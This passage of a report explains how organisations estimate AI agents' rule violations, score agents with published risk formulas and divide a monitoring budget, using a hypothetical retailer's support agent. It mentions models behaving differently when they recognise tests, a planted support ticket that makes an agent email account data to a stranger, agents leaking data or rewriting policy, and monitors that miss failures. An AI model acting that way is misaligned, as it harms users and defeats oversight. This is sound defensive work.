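**Tests** let an organisation count violations before customers use the agent, but test cases differ from ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, compared two ways of forecasting how often a new chat model would misbehave. One used prompts chosen to be challenging. The other replayed real conversations. According to OpenAI, the researchers removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write another and counted the failures. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted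 the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts, which is close to chance.

These results come from the company that makes the models, and its comparisons of forecasting error covered only 11 and 4 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers also found that models recognised traditional tests as tests much more often than they recognised replayed conversations as tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Agents are the hardest to test by replay because their actions depend on files, databases and outside services that the test has to imitate.

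Detecting rare violations requires very large tests. In a related study of 100,000 public conversations, OpenAI notes that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. In general, after n runs without a violation, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. If the retailer's agent deletes nothing in 1,000 test runs, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30 per 10,000. To show that it is no higher than the estimated 1 per 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 runs without a deletion, or three months of work.

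**Logs of similar agents** record real tasks and real users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent and through its programming interface, and assessed, among other things, whether the agents' actions were risky. Few organisations have logs on that scale, and coding sessions reveal little about refunds. The retailer would learn more from the logs of its own earlier chatbot or of an agent with the same tools at another shop. It would still underestimate how often rules are broken if it counted only the violations that somebody noticed, and a new model or tool can make old rates irrelevant.

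**Expert judgement** is available for any rule, even one that no agent has broken, but experts may interpret the same scale differently. Cox warns that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk, and Krisper cites findings that people avoid the ends of a scale. Krisper also criticises a car safety standard that separates "a few times per year" from "once a month or more often", because an event that happens six times a year is hard to place.

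Asking for numbers removes some of this ambiguity. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation, in which experts answer set questions and the organiser checks how accurate their estimates usually are. The retailer could ask a support manager, a security engineer and a lawyer how many of 10,000 runs will break each rule. Each would first work alone to write down low, best and high estimates, so that the most senior person does not sway the others. They would then compare reasons and revise their estimates. To check for overconfidence, the retailer could include questions with known answers, such as last year's number of mistaken refunds, and see how often the experts' ranges contain the correct answer.

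**Model judges** can count violations in runs or grade a list of failures directly. They can read far more than people can, but their direct grades are unreliable. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of AI tools for failure analysis, reports that language models grade severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently and that a person needs to check the grades. It also reports that other machine-learning methods make the grades more consistent. Consistent grades can still be wrong, so consistency alone is a weak reason to trust a method.

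Reid and colleagues advise combining several kinds of evidence and increasing an agent's exposure to real consequences in stages. If the estimate from tests is 5 violations and the experts' estimate is 50, the organisation should find out why they differ before averaging them. The experts may be thinking of attacks that the tests left out.

### How far raters agree

In most recent studies of agreement, people or models judge what a system has already done. The results show how reliably an organisation can count violations in tests and logs, but not whether anyone can predict how often a rule will be broken, as an a priori score requires.

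People agree fairly well when they judge actions that AI agents have already taken. *AURA-Eval* (2026) asked three people to label agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and they agreed 88.9% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 runs by agents that operate a computer. Both were specialists working on the project, and each case had its own safety criteria, so other raters would probably agree less.

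When people disagree about a risk, the gap may be large. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people graded the risk of an agent's tool calls from 0, "likely severe risk", to 3, "certain no risk". They gave the same grade 91.5% of the time and came within one grade 91.7% of the time, so almost every disagreement was by two grades or more, the difference between a serious problem and a minor one.

Model judges often agree with people nearly as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which looked for violations in chat replies, a judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, while people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges graded the severity of written reasoning and answers from 1 to 5 and agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. Neither study looked at agents using tools.

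Some studies of agents report high agreement between judges and people partly because of how they measured it. In *LPS-Bench*, the judge matched people on 96.2% of runs after the researchers excluded six on which the people disagreed with each other. *AgentBoundary* reports 96.7% agreement between judge and people on tool-call risk, but counts grades one apart as agreement. On its scale from 0 to 3, a judge that always answered 2 would count as agreeing on every call except those that people considered likely to be severe. In *AURA-Eval*, the judges' most common answer on whether an action was safe matched the human label 78.6% of the time, on a set of cases that deliberately included some that divided the judges.

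A model judge can also miscount rare violations badly even when people agree with most of its verdicts. *ShellBench* (2026) had people check a model judge that marked agents' work against narrow yes-or-no criteria, and they agreed with 89.9% of its verdicts. On the safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. The judge had therefore failed 7 of the 88 results that people considered safe, or 8%. If a judge made that error at the same rate across the retailer's 10,000 runs, it would report about 800 false violations of a rule that the agent breaks once or twice. The sample was small and chosen to include different kinds of cases, so the rate may not apply to the retailer's runs. But even a rate of 0.1% would produce ten false reports, and the retailer would have to check each one before using the count. For deletion, the retailer can avoid the problem by counting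 the tool calls with ordinary code.

Judges seem to agree more when risks are defined precisely. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three model judges graded 1,200 answers to medical questions. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 for risks that the instructions tied to particular wording, such as how an answer stated a dose. It fell to 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines, which required clinical judgement. The retailer can expect similarly low agreement on its tone rule.

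Across all label types in *AURA-Eval*, the panel's answer matched the human answer 76.5% of the time, and 97.7% of the time when all five judges agreed. An organisation could therefore accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a person, though unanimity is less reassuring if the judges are closely related models.

These studies offer little help in estimating severity before launch. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) grades the severity of agent failures by how far the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how freely the agent was acting and whether someone could detect the problem first. The paper describes these grades as illustrative and not empirically validated. A retailer could reasonably use the criteria as a checklist for its own estimates, but should keep detection separate for the reason given above.

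### Recording uncertainty as a range

A single figure looks equally certain whether it comes from a year of logs or a guess in a meeting. Recording a low and a high estimate beside it shows the difference. Suppose the retailer thinks each of its estimates could be half or double the true figure. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives:

| Rule | Low | Estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
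| Customer data | $10,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Identity checks | $5,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Refunds | $3,000 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| Deletion | $1,250 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Tone | $625 | $2,500 | $10,000 |

The ranges for every pair of rules overlap, except those for customer data and tone, which meet at $10,000. Comparing the ranges this way overstates the uncertainty, because the estimates of a rule's violations and loss are unlikely to both be wrong by the maximum in the same direction. Krisper recommends Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a number of violations and a loss from their ranges, multiplies them and records the results. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. There is about a one in five chance that identity checks cost the retailer more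 than customer data, and slightly more than a one in four chance that refunds cost more than identity checks. The chance that tone costs more than customer data is about one in 2,000.

Because the ranges overlap, the retailer shouldn't treat the two rules very differently, though it can still rank identity checks above refunds, since it expects to lose more from them. If the ranking would decide which rule gets a costly monitor, the retailer should first look for evidence that narrows the ranges, such as a review of a few hundred old refunds. It doesn't need more precise estimates if both rules would get the same monitor anyway.

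A lopsided range should change the ranking, because expected loss depends on the average of the possibilities and not on the most likely one. Suppose the retailer has only the 1,000 clean test runs and thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent wrongly deletes records once per 10,000 runs and a 10% chance that it does so 30 times. The most likely figure is still 1, but the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 violations.

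At $5,000 each, the expected loss is $19,500, which puts deletion above refunds and just below identity checks. The rest of the example keeps the estimate of 1 and assumes that better evidence has ruled out the higher rate.

The top of a range can also justify moving a rule up when the organisation could not survive a loss that large. A retailer with $100,000 in reserve might reasonably put customer data first, even if identity checks had a higher expected loss, because the range for customer data extends to $160,000 in a month. This is a decision about how much risk to accept, so the retailer should record it separately and leave the estimate of expected loss unchanged.

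## Scoring a whole agent with published formulas

Scores for individual rules leave out behaviour that no rule covers. Some schemes therefore score the whole agent and use the result to set a default level of oversight for everything it does. The score also helps an organisation with dozens of agents decide which to examine first.

Banks keep an inventory of their statistical models and put each one in a tier according to how much its errors could matter. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) extends this practice to agents. Before launch, a top-tier agent must pass tests with planted instructions and extreme tool inputs, and supply at least 500 samples of its written reasoning for later comparison. A bottom-tier agent needs only a check on its outputs and 50 samples. After launch, the system checks for unauthorised changes to the agent's instructions at every run in the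 top tier, daily in the middle tier and weekly in the bottom tier.

Three of the published formulas below score an agent, one scores a security flaw in an agent, and one scores a single action. Somebody has to choose the grades that go into each formula, so each result for the retailer's agent depends on the grades listed with it.

### MI9's Agency-Risk Index

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a framework for monitoring agents and restricting them when they misbehave. It includes an Agency-Risk Index based on what an agent is able to do. An assessor grades the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity, which is how much the agent carries over from one session to the next. The formula averages the grades within each group and then averages the three groups. Since every group has four criteria, this is the same as

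Agency-Risk Index = sum of the twelve grades ÷ 36.

The retailer grades its agent as follows:

| Group | Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Planning | 2 | Makes plans of four or more steps that depend on what it finds |
| Autonomy | Goals | 1 | Adjusts details of the task but not its purpose |
| Autonomy | Use of tools | 1 | Uses one tool after another |
| Autonomy | Decision authority | 2 | Acts alone except on large refunds |
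| Adaptability | Strategy | 0 | Has a fixed strategy |
| Adaptability | Learning from results | 0 | Does not learn from past runs |
| Adaptability | Response to circumstances | 1 | Has set responses to known situations |
| Adaptability | Response to people | 1 | Varies its style a little within its role |
| Continuity | Memory | 1 | Remembers the current conversation |
| Continuity | Link between sessions | 1 | Sees earlier messages about the same order |
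| Continuity | Tracking of state | 1 | Keeps track of the current task |
| Continuity | Accumulated knowledge | 0 | Keeps nothing for other tasks |

The grades add up to 11, which gives an index of 0.31. The four tiers end at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, so the agent falls in the second, which MI9 calls "semi-agentic". Two points fewer would put it in the lowest tier, and two assessors could easily differ by that much on criteria like these. Agents in higher tiers get more kinds of monitoring, more frequent checks and a stricter response to the same violation.

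The index measures agency but not harm. None of its twelve criteria concerns money, personal data or whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues consider some of these factors later, when the system selects a response to a violation. In their example, they grade financial exposure, legal context and difficulty of recovery from 1 to 3, but these grades do not affect the agent's tier.

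Adding the three groups' scores together also loses information. Wang and colleagues argue that autonomy calls for controls on permissions, adaptability calls for monitoring of behaviour, and continuity calls for oversight of what the agent stores. But an agent with all 12 points for autonomy and none in the other groups gets 0.33, the same score as an agent with 4 points in each group. An organisation that uses the index should therefore keep the three subtotals.

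In one of MI9's examples, a support agent starts rewriting the company's refund policy during live chats, and its index then rises to 0.71. The formula cannot produce that figure from whole-number grades, because 25 points give 0.69 and 26 give 0.72. The example illustrates how a score can change with behaviour, but it isn't a worked calculation.

### The inherent risk score in *Recursive Governance*

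Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj include harm directly. Their score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T,

where I is impact, A is autonomy and T is a score for the agent's tools.

**Impact** rates, from 1 to 10, the most harm a wrong or manipulated output could do. An agent that only looks up information gets 1, one that advises a person making important decisions gets 5, and one that controls trading or lending without human confirmation gets 10. The manager of the business line chooses the grade, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. The retailer chooses 6 because its agent pays refunds and emails personal data without confirmation but handles fairly small sums.

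**Autonomy** runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The retailer's agent gets 4, the grade for agents that handle routine actions without review and refer exceptions to a person.

**The tool score** adds up a weight for each tool the agent could use, whether or not it uses it:

| Tool | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | Read-only, internal | 0.5 |
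| Look up an order | Read-only, internal | 0.5 |
| Change account details | Can write, reversible | 2.5 |
| Send an email | Can write, irreversible | 5 |
| Pay a refund | Can write, irreversible | 5 |
| Delete a record | Can write, irreversible | 5 |

The total is 18.5, just under the cap of 20. The agent's score is therefore

R = 0.6 × (6 × 4) + 0.4 × 18.5 = 21.8

out of a maximum of 38. The middle tier runs from 15.2 to 28.5, so the agent falls there, and would do so with any impact grade from 4 to 8. (Tier 1 is the highest tier in this scheme and the lowest in MI9.)

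Multiplying impact by autonomy has the same weakness as multiplying grades in a risk matrix. An agent with an impact of 10 that needs approval for every action gets the same product as an agent with an impact of 2 and no oversight.

The cap on the tool score stops a harmless agent from reaching a high tier just because it has many tools. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that indexes documents, with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Its tool score would be 30, but the cap cuts this to 20, and the agent scores 9.2 overall, well inside the bottom tier. If the formula added the uncapped tool score to impact times autonomy, the agent would score 32, and 30 of those points would come from its tools.

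The number of tools alone can raise an agent's tier unless its other grades are low, although the paper claims it never can. For example, an agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 scores 9.8 with four read-only tools, which puts it in the bottom tier. With forty, it scores 17.0 and moves up to the middle tier. The weights also make forty internal read-only tools count the same as four tools that can move money.

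### How risk spreads from a failing agent

A score based only on an agent's own design can become out of date when another agent it relies on fails. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj draw the inventory as a network, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails a behaviour test, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. It also adds 15 points to a dependent agent's score for each failed agent upstream of it and 5 for each blocked one.

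Suppose the retailer's customer-service agent relied on another agent to check customers' identities, and the identity agent failed its test. The customer-service agent's score would rise from 21.8 to 36.8, and the system would block it. A third agent that wrote reports from the customer-service agent's records would gain 20 points, 15 for the failed agent and 5 for the blocked one, and would also stop.

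The extra points show staff how deeply an agent is involved in the failure, but they do not determine whether it is blocked. If a high total were enough to block an agent, the system would block the riskiest agents even when nothing had gone wrong.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 invented agents at a bank and caused the one that executes trades to fail. The system blocked the six agents that depended on the failed agent and left the other ten running. One of the six only formats reports, and its score rose from 4.8 to 29.8.

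This rule works well to keep errors from spreading, but it can be disruptive. It blocks any agent that uses a failed agent's output, whether once a month or in every run. The retailer might prefer to send customers to staff for identity checks and keep the rest of the service running.

### OWASP's AIVSS

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has designed a score called AIVSS for security flaws in AI agents. Version 0.8 starts with the flaw's rating under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for flaws in software. It then adds an uplift, on the grounds that an agent's abilities can make the same flaw more damaging:

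uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors is 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated.

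For the retailer, the obvious flaw to score is the planted support ticket that makes the agent email account details to a stranger. Suppose an assessor gives it a CVSS score of 6.9. The agent gets 1 for autonomy, because it acts in the live system without approval, and 1 for natural language, because customers' messages steer its tools. It gets 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory. It gets 0 for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself. The factors add up to 4.5, so with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no effective defences

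AIVSS = 6.9 + (3.1 × 0.45 × 0.97) = 8.3.

The uplift moves the flaw from the medium band to the high band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. Strong defences would lower the score to 5.5, below the original CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor. Like the detection grade in a risk priority number, the mitigation factor lowers the score of a well-monitored flaw. A retailer that uses AIVSS to decide where to put monitors should therefore calculate the factor without the monitors it is considering.

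The AIVSS formula tends to push scores together near the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, while AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven flaws rated critical and three high. OWASP advises against ranking flaws by decimals within a band, so an organisation with these ten flaws would have little basis for choosing among the seven critical ones.

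OWASP also warns against averaging the scores of different flaws, so AIVSS has no formula for the whole agent. A committee uses the individual scores and its own judgement to classify the agent as high, moderate or low risk. The classification determines how much review and testing the agent needs before release.

### AURA and KYA

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score actions. For each action, a language model or a person chooses the dimensions of risk that matter, such as privacy, and scores the action from 0 to 1 on each. A dimension can have several scores for different parts of the context, with weights that add up to 1. The gamma score multiplies each dimension's average by that dimension's weight and adds up the results:

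gamma = u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + u₃s₃ + …

Here u is the weight of a dimension and s is the action's average score on it. Dividing by the total weight and multiplying by 100 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the retailer's agent is about to email account details, either to an unknown address or to the one on file:

| Dimension and weight | Part of the context and weight | Unknown address | Address on file |
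|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, 3 | Recipient, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Privacy, 3 | Contents, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reversibility, 2 | Whole action, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Human oversight, 1 | Whole action, 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For the unknown address, the privacy average is 0.74 and the score is

100 × (3 × 0.74 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6) ÷ 6 = 77.

The email to the address on file scores 53. Under AURA's sample thresholds, the system approves actions below 30, adds safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers anything higher to a person. It would stop the email to the stranger and might ask the customer to confirm the email to the address on file.

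An average can hide a serious problem in one dimension. If the email scored 1 for privacy and 0 for the other two dimensions, its total would be only 50. Satta Chiris and Mishra partly address this by also calculating how unevenly the risk is spread, and they recommend looking at the outliers when the total is low but the spread is high. AURA can break an agent into actions and score each one, but it has no formula for combining the scores. The retailer could use the highest score as a cautious summary of the agent, since an average over all its actions would mostly reflect harmless lookups.

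*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that gives each agent a static score of up to 100. The software adds up risk factors in a similar way to AIVSS, then multiplies the total when certain factors occur together. These multipliers can only raise the score, and together they can at most double it. An agent that delegates work to risky agents can gain up to 25 more points, because an attacker may compromise one of them to influence the agent in charge. An organisation can only make the default weights stricter. KYA tracks an agent's behaviour at runtime separately from this static score.

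### What raises each score

MI9 and *Recursive Governance* can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose the retailer has two more agents. One researches competitors' prices on public websites. It makes its own plans, learns from experience and remembers what it finds, but it can only read. The other reads an invoice and pays it in a single step, with no memory and no human approval.

| Agent | MI9 index | MI9 tier | *Recursive Governance* score | *Recursive Governance* tier |
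|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price research | 0.83 | Highest of four | 10.0 | Lowest of three |
| Customer service | 0.31 | Second lowest | 21.8 | Middle |
| Invoice payment | 0.08 | Lowest | 32.0 | Highest |

The research agent scores 30 of 36 points under MI9. In the other formula, its impact is 2, its autonomy is 5, and its ten read-only external tools have a weight of 1 each. The payment agent scores only 3 points under MI9, all for decision authority. In the other formula, its impact is 10, its autonomy is 5, and its one tool has a weight of 5.

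The second order makes more sense for deciding how much to monitor, since a wrong payment will usually cost the retailer more than a poor summary of prices. MI9's criteria are more useful for deciding how to monitor. A few lines of code can check the amount and recipient of a payment, but a person may have to read whole runs to find out what the research agent is doing.

Requiring human approval also lowers some scores much more than others. If a person had to approve everything the customer-service agent did, its MI9 index would fall to 0.25 and its *Recursive Governance* score to 11.0, which would put it in the lowest tier of both schemes. The AIVSS score for the planted ticket would fall only from 8.3 to 8.0. The AURA score for the email to a stranger would fall from 77 to 67 if its oversight score dropped to zero, and would still be high.

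The two larger reductions assume that the reviewer pays attention. Because of approval fatigue, an organisation should let an approval step lower an agent's tier only if it has evidence that its reviewers catch violations.

### What the evaluations tested

MI9's evaluation used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of them without an attack. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and judged the results. Wang and colleagues compared MI9 with two combinations of existing tools, each of which paired a logging system with a program that enforces policies:

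| System | Violations detected | Violations stopped |
|---|---|---|
| MI9 | 99.81% | 57.8% |
| OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent | 93.98% | 11.6% |
| LangSmith with Open Policy Agent | 68.52% | 2.0% |

MI9's reported false positive rate was 0.0121%, but this is the share of its alarms that were false. An organisation would also need to know what share of harmless runs set off an alarm.

The comparison favoured MI9 because the scenarios used its own format for recording events, including changes to an agent's goals and memory, and the other systems did not receive those events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing in live use. The experiment tested only the monitors and did not measure whether agents with a higher Agency-Risk Index broke more rules or did more harm.

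The simulation in *Recursive Governance* used no language model. It did calculate scores, but Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the grades, the connections and the failure themselves, so it could only show that the code followed the formulas. They also tested a monitor for changes in an agent's reasoning, using random vectors in place of real text. They altered the vectors for the failed agent and the six blocked ones, and the monitor flagged those seven agents and none of the other ten.

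None of the five schemes' scores have been compared with later incidents. Quadri reports that KYA detected 89% of 1,200 attacks generated by the security testing tools PyRIT and Garak, but this does not show whether the static score identifies risky agents. OWASP's ten examples are illustrations. Satta Chiris and Mishra describe one case, in which an agent signing up for a website scores 58 and has to confirm the user's email address first. They list reduced data leakage among the benefits they observed but give no measurements.

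People also set the weights by hand. MI9 weights its three groups equally. OWASP calls its lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results. AURA leaves most weights to the user, and its example gives 50% of the total to universal concerns, 40% to industry concerns and 10% to concerns about the particular action. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the 0.6 and 0.4 in their formula, and say that a real organisation should set the cap on tools from its own operating data.

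These choices can change an agent's tier. If the weights in *Recursive Governance* were 0.4 for impact and autonomy and 0.6 for tools, the maximum score would be 32 and the middle tier would start at 12.8. The document indexer with 60 read-only tools would score exactly 12.8 and move up to the middle tier, which the cap was meant to prevent.

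## Dividing the monitoring budget between rules

An organisation gets the most from its monitoring budget by funding the checks that prevent the most loss per dollar, which are not always the checks on its highest-scoring rules. A high-scoring rule may need an expensive monitor that misses many violations, while a few lines of code can stop every violation of a lower-scoring one. To divide the budget, the organisation needs to know what each check costs and how much of the expected loss it prevents.

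### Kinds of check

Checks range from settings that cost almost nothing per run to people who read runs one at a time:

| Kind of check | What the organisation pays for | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Removed permission | Upkeep, and work the agent can no longer do | Actions the agent never needs |
| Fixed-code check | Writing and maintaining the code | Amounts, recipients, counts and the order of steps |
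| Small classifier | Collecting examples and retuning | Runs that look unlike normal ones |
| Language-model judge | Tokens and delay on every run it reads | Rules that depend on meaning |
| Human review | Staff time | A small number of unclear cases |

Removing a permission is the most reliable check, because an agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have. The retailer's agent never needs to delete customer records, so the retailer can take away the deletion tool. Permissions can be hard to maintain when an agent's work keeps changing. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate a coding agent from the rest of a computer, as safe but a lot of work, because somebody has to configure each new capability. People also tend to give permissions back. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let it run certain commands without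 asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested the next three kinds on agents that used real tools. Dubey planted most of the failures, such as corrupted search results and repeated tool errors. The fixed code added up the figures the agent received from its tools and compared the sum with the total in the agent's answer. It caught 60% of failed runs, or 96% when it also checked whether the agent had made every required tool call. It raised no false alarms on 63 sound runs, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. The method only suits tasks whose answers a program can recompute.

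The small classifier learned what healthy runs look like and flagged departures from them. It took under a millisecond per step, including data preparation. On the same runs as the fixed code, it caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. It also needed retuning for each agent. When Dubey tuned it on one language model and applied it to another, it did no better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, the classifier in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* caught 71% of failures in Dubey's own collection. It caught only 4.8% in another research group's collection, mainly because most of those runs ended within three steps of going wrong, too soon for the classifier to accumulate evidence.

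The language-model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 54.8% of failures and flagged 5.2% of sound cases. Dubey had assumed 90% and 2%, so an organisation should measure a judge on its own runs before budgeting for one. The judge caught every agent that had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those that had absorbed corrupted content. The classifier caught every agent that had absorbed corrupted content. Adding a different kind of check may therefore help more than upgrading the existing one.

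Judges can also use many tokens and slow agents down. In *QuadSentinel*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared three systems in which language models monitor other agents. Their own system used almost as many tokens as the agents it monitored and added 33% to the running time. GuardAgent used the most tokens, 2.66 times as many as the agents, and more than doubled the running time. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* also warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agent.

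Human review works best when people see few cases. The paid testers who reviewed a coding agent's commands stopped fewer of the dangerous ones as their sessions went on. Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users reject 3% of its permission requests but 39% of its plans. People probably read the plans more carefully, though the plans may also be wrong more often.

Combining these checks lets an organisation reserve the ones that use the most resources for actions that need them. In the design Anthropic describes for Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow tools that can only read or search, as well as edits inside the user's project, because the user can review and undo those later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a model judge. The judge first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons in writing only if that decision is to block.

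### Loss avoided per dollar

The value of a check depends on three estimates:

loss avoided per dollar = expected monthly loss × share of loss prevented ÷ monthly cost of the check

The retailer has a possible check for each rule:

| Rule | Kind of check | Monthly cost | Share of loss prevented | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Fixed code | $100 | 100% | $12,000 | $120.00 |
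| Deletion | Removed permission | $50 | 100% | $5,000 | $100.00 |
| Customer data | Model judge | $3,000 | 80% | $32,000 | $10.67 |
| Identity checks | Model judge and staff | $4,000 | 70% | $14,000 | $3.50 |
| Tone | Model judge | $2,000 | 90% | $2,250 | $1.13 |

Suppose the retailer has $7,000 a month to spend. If it works down the list of expected losses, it spends the whole budget on the customer data and identity checks and avoids $46,000 in losses. If it instead funds only checks that avoid more than $5 in losses per dollar spent, it buys the refund, deletion and customer data checks, which avoid $49,000 and cost $3,150.

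The rule works because moving a dollar from a check that avoids $3.50 of loss per dollar to one that avoids $120 reduces the total loss. In practice, the retailer usually has to buy all of a check or none of it. After buying the best three, it has $3,850 left, which is $150 too little for the identity check. It could buy the tone check instead, raising the total loss avoided to $51,250. Finding another $150 would be far better, because all the checks except tone cost $7,150 together and avoid $63,000. With only five checks, the retailer can compare all 32 combinations in a spreadsheet.

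A retailer that trusted its estimates and had enough money would fund every check that avoided more than $1 of expected losses per dollar spent. This retailer set its cutoff at $5 because it thinks its true expected losses could be as low as a quarter of its estimates. A check therefore has to avoid more than $4 of estimated losses per dollar to be sure of paying for itself, and the extra dollar allows for a check that works less well than expected. If losses were that low, the identity check would cost $4,000 and avoid $3,500, while the customer data check would cost $3,000 and avoid $8,000.

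If the estimates are right, rejecting the identity check out of caution costs the retailer $10,000 a month. The retailer could run the check for a month to test the estimates, or apply it only to the riskiest runs. Suppose 80% of the identity losses come from the quarter of runs in which somebody asks to change account details. Checking only those runs would cost about $1,000 and avoid $11,200 in losses, which easily passes the cutoff.

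Several things can make these figures misleading:

- **Detection may come too late.** The formula needs the share of loss prevented, which can be much lower than the catch rate. When a check flagged a run, Dubey went back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and restarted it from there. This rescued 45% of failed runs, although the fixed-code checks could detect at least 60%.
- **Checks overlap.** The customer data check leaves $8,000 of expected loss, so a second check on that rule can avoid at most $8,000, however good it is. Costs overlap as well. A judge that already reads whole runs for leaked data could look for missing identity checks for less than $4,000, though it might do both jobs less well.
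- **Some costs are easy to leave out.** These include staff time spent on false alarms and the work of collecting the data a monitor reads. Partnership on AI found that common software for building agents does not consistently produce the records that companies need to monitor them.
- **Averages hide disasters.** The retailer should first pay for any limit it needs to survive, such as a cap on how many customer records the agent can open in a run.

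Other advice on dividing the budget focuses on risk. Srikumar and Nguyen object that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. Such a hospital would neglect its sickest patients, but it should still consider price, because otherwise it might spend its whole budget on one patient when the same money could have protected fifty.

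Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. It bases the need for failure detection on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. These factors are useful for sorting a long list before estimating losses, but not for dividing a budget. Paying a refund, deleting a record and sending an email all count as irreversible, yet the retailer's checks cost $100 for refunds, $50 for deletions and $3,000 for emails. Broad categories can also be wrong. The group lists scheduling as low-stakes, but the calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues studied revealed a medical appointment to the user's coworkers.

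### Sending only serious findings to people

Monitors often produce more findings than people can read, so the organisation also has to divide its reviewers' time. Severity triage grades each finding by the harm it could represent and sends only the serious ones to a person. Boston and colleagues tried this on the findings from their 220 synthetic audit runs. They sent 10,210 findings graded "marginal" to automated tracking and 243 graded "critical" to people, which reduced the number people had to review by a factor of 43.

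Most of the reduction came from dropping repeated findings. One monitor reported the same fault 10,057 times because part of the system treated every document as an invoice. Grouping identical findings would have shortened the list just as effectively. The critical findings were repetitive too, and 220 of the 243 had the same cause. They came from a monitor that compared the number of documents expected with the number processed, and it reported missing documents in every run because the test software had counted hidden files created by macOS.

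Each monitor gave all its findings the same severity grade, so the triage amounted to deciding in advance which monitors' findings people should pay attention to. The full method also uses how likely a failure is and how far its effects spread, but the experiment used only severity.

Choosing 243 findings at random would also have cut the review load by a factor of 43, so the smaller load is not evidence that the right cases reached the reviewers. The errors planted in 100 of the runs could have tested this, but the monitors could not tell those runs from the rest. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the triage would keep real errors or discard them.

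The retailer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its triage sends 200 of the month's 10,000 runs to a human reviewer. The review load falls by a factor of 50 whether those runs include both of the expected customer data violations or neither. If the triage were no better than random selection, the reviewer would have about a 96% chance of seeing neither.

To judge triage, an organisation needs to know what share of real violations reaches a reviewer. It can plant violations and count how many reach a reviewer, or have someone read a random sample of what triage set aside. Boston and colleagues' design included periodic sampling of marginal findings, but in the experiment all 10,210 marginal findings went to automated tracking without human review.

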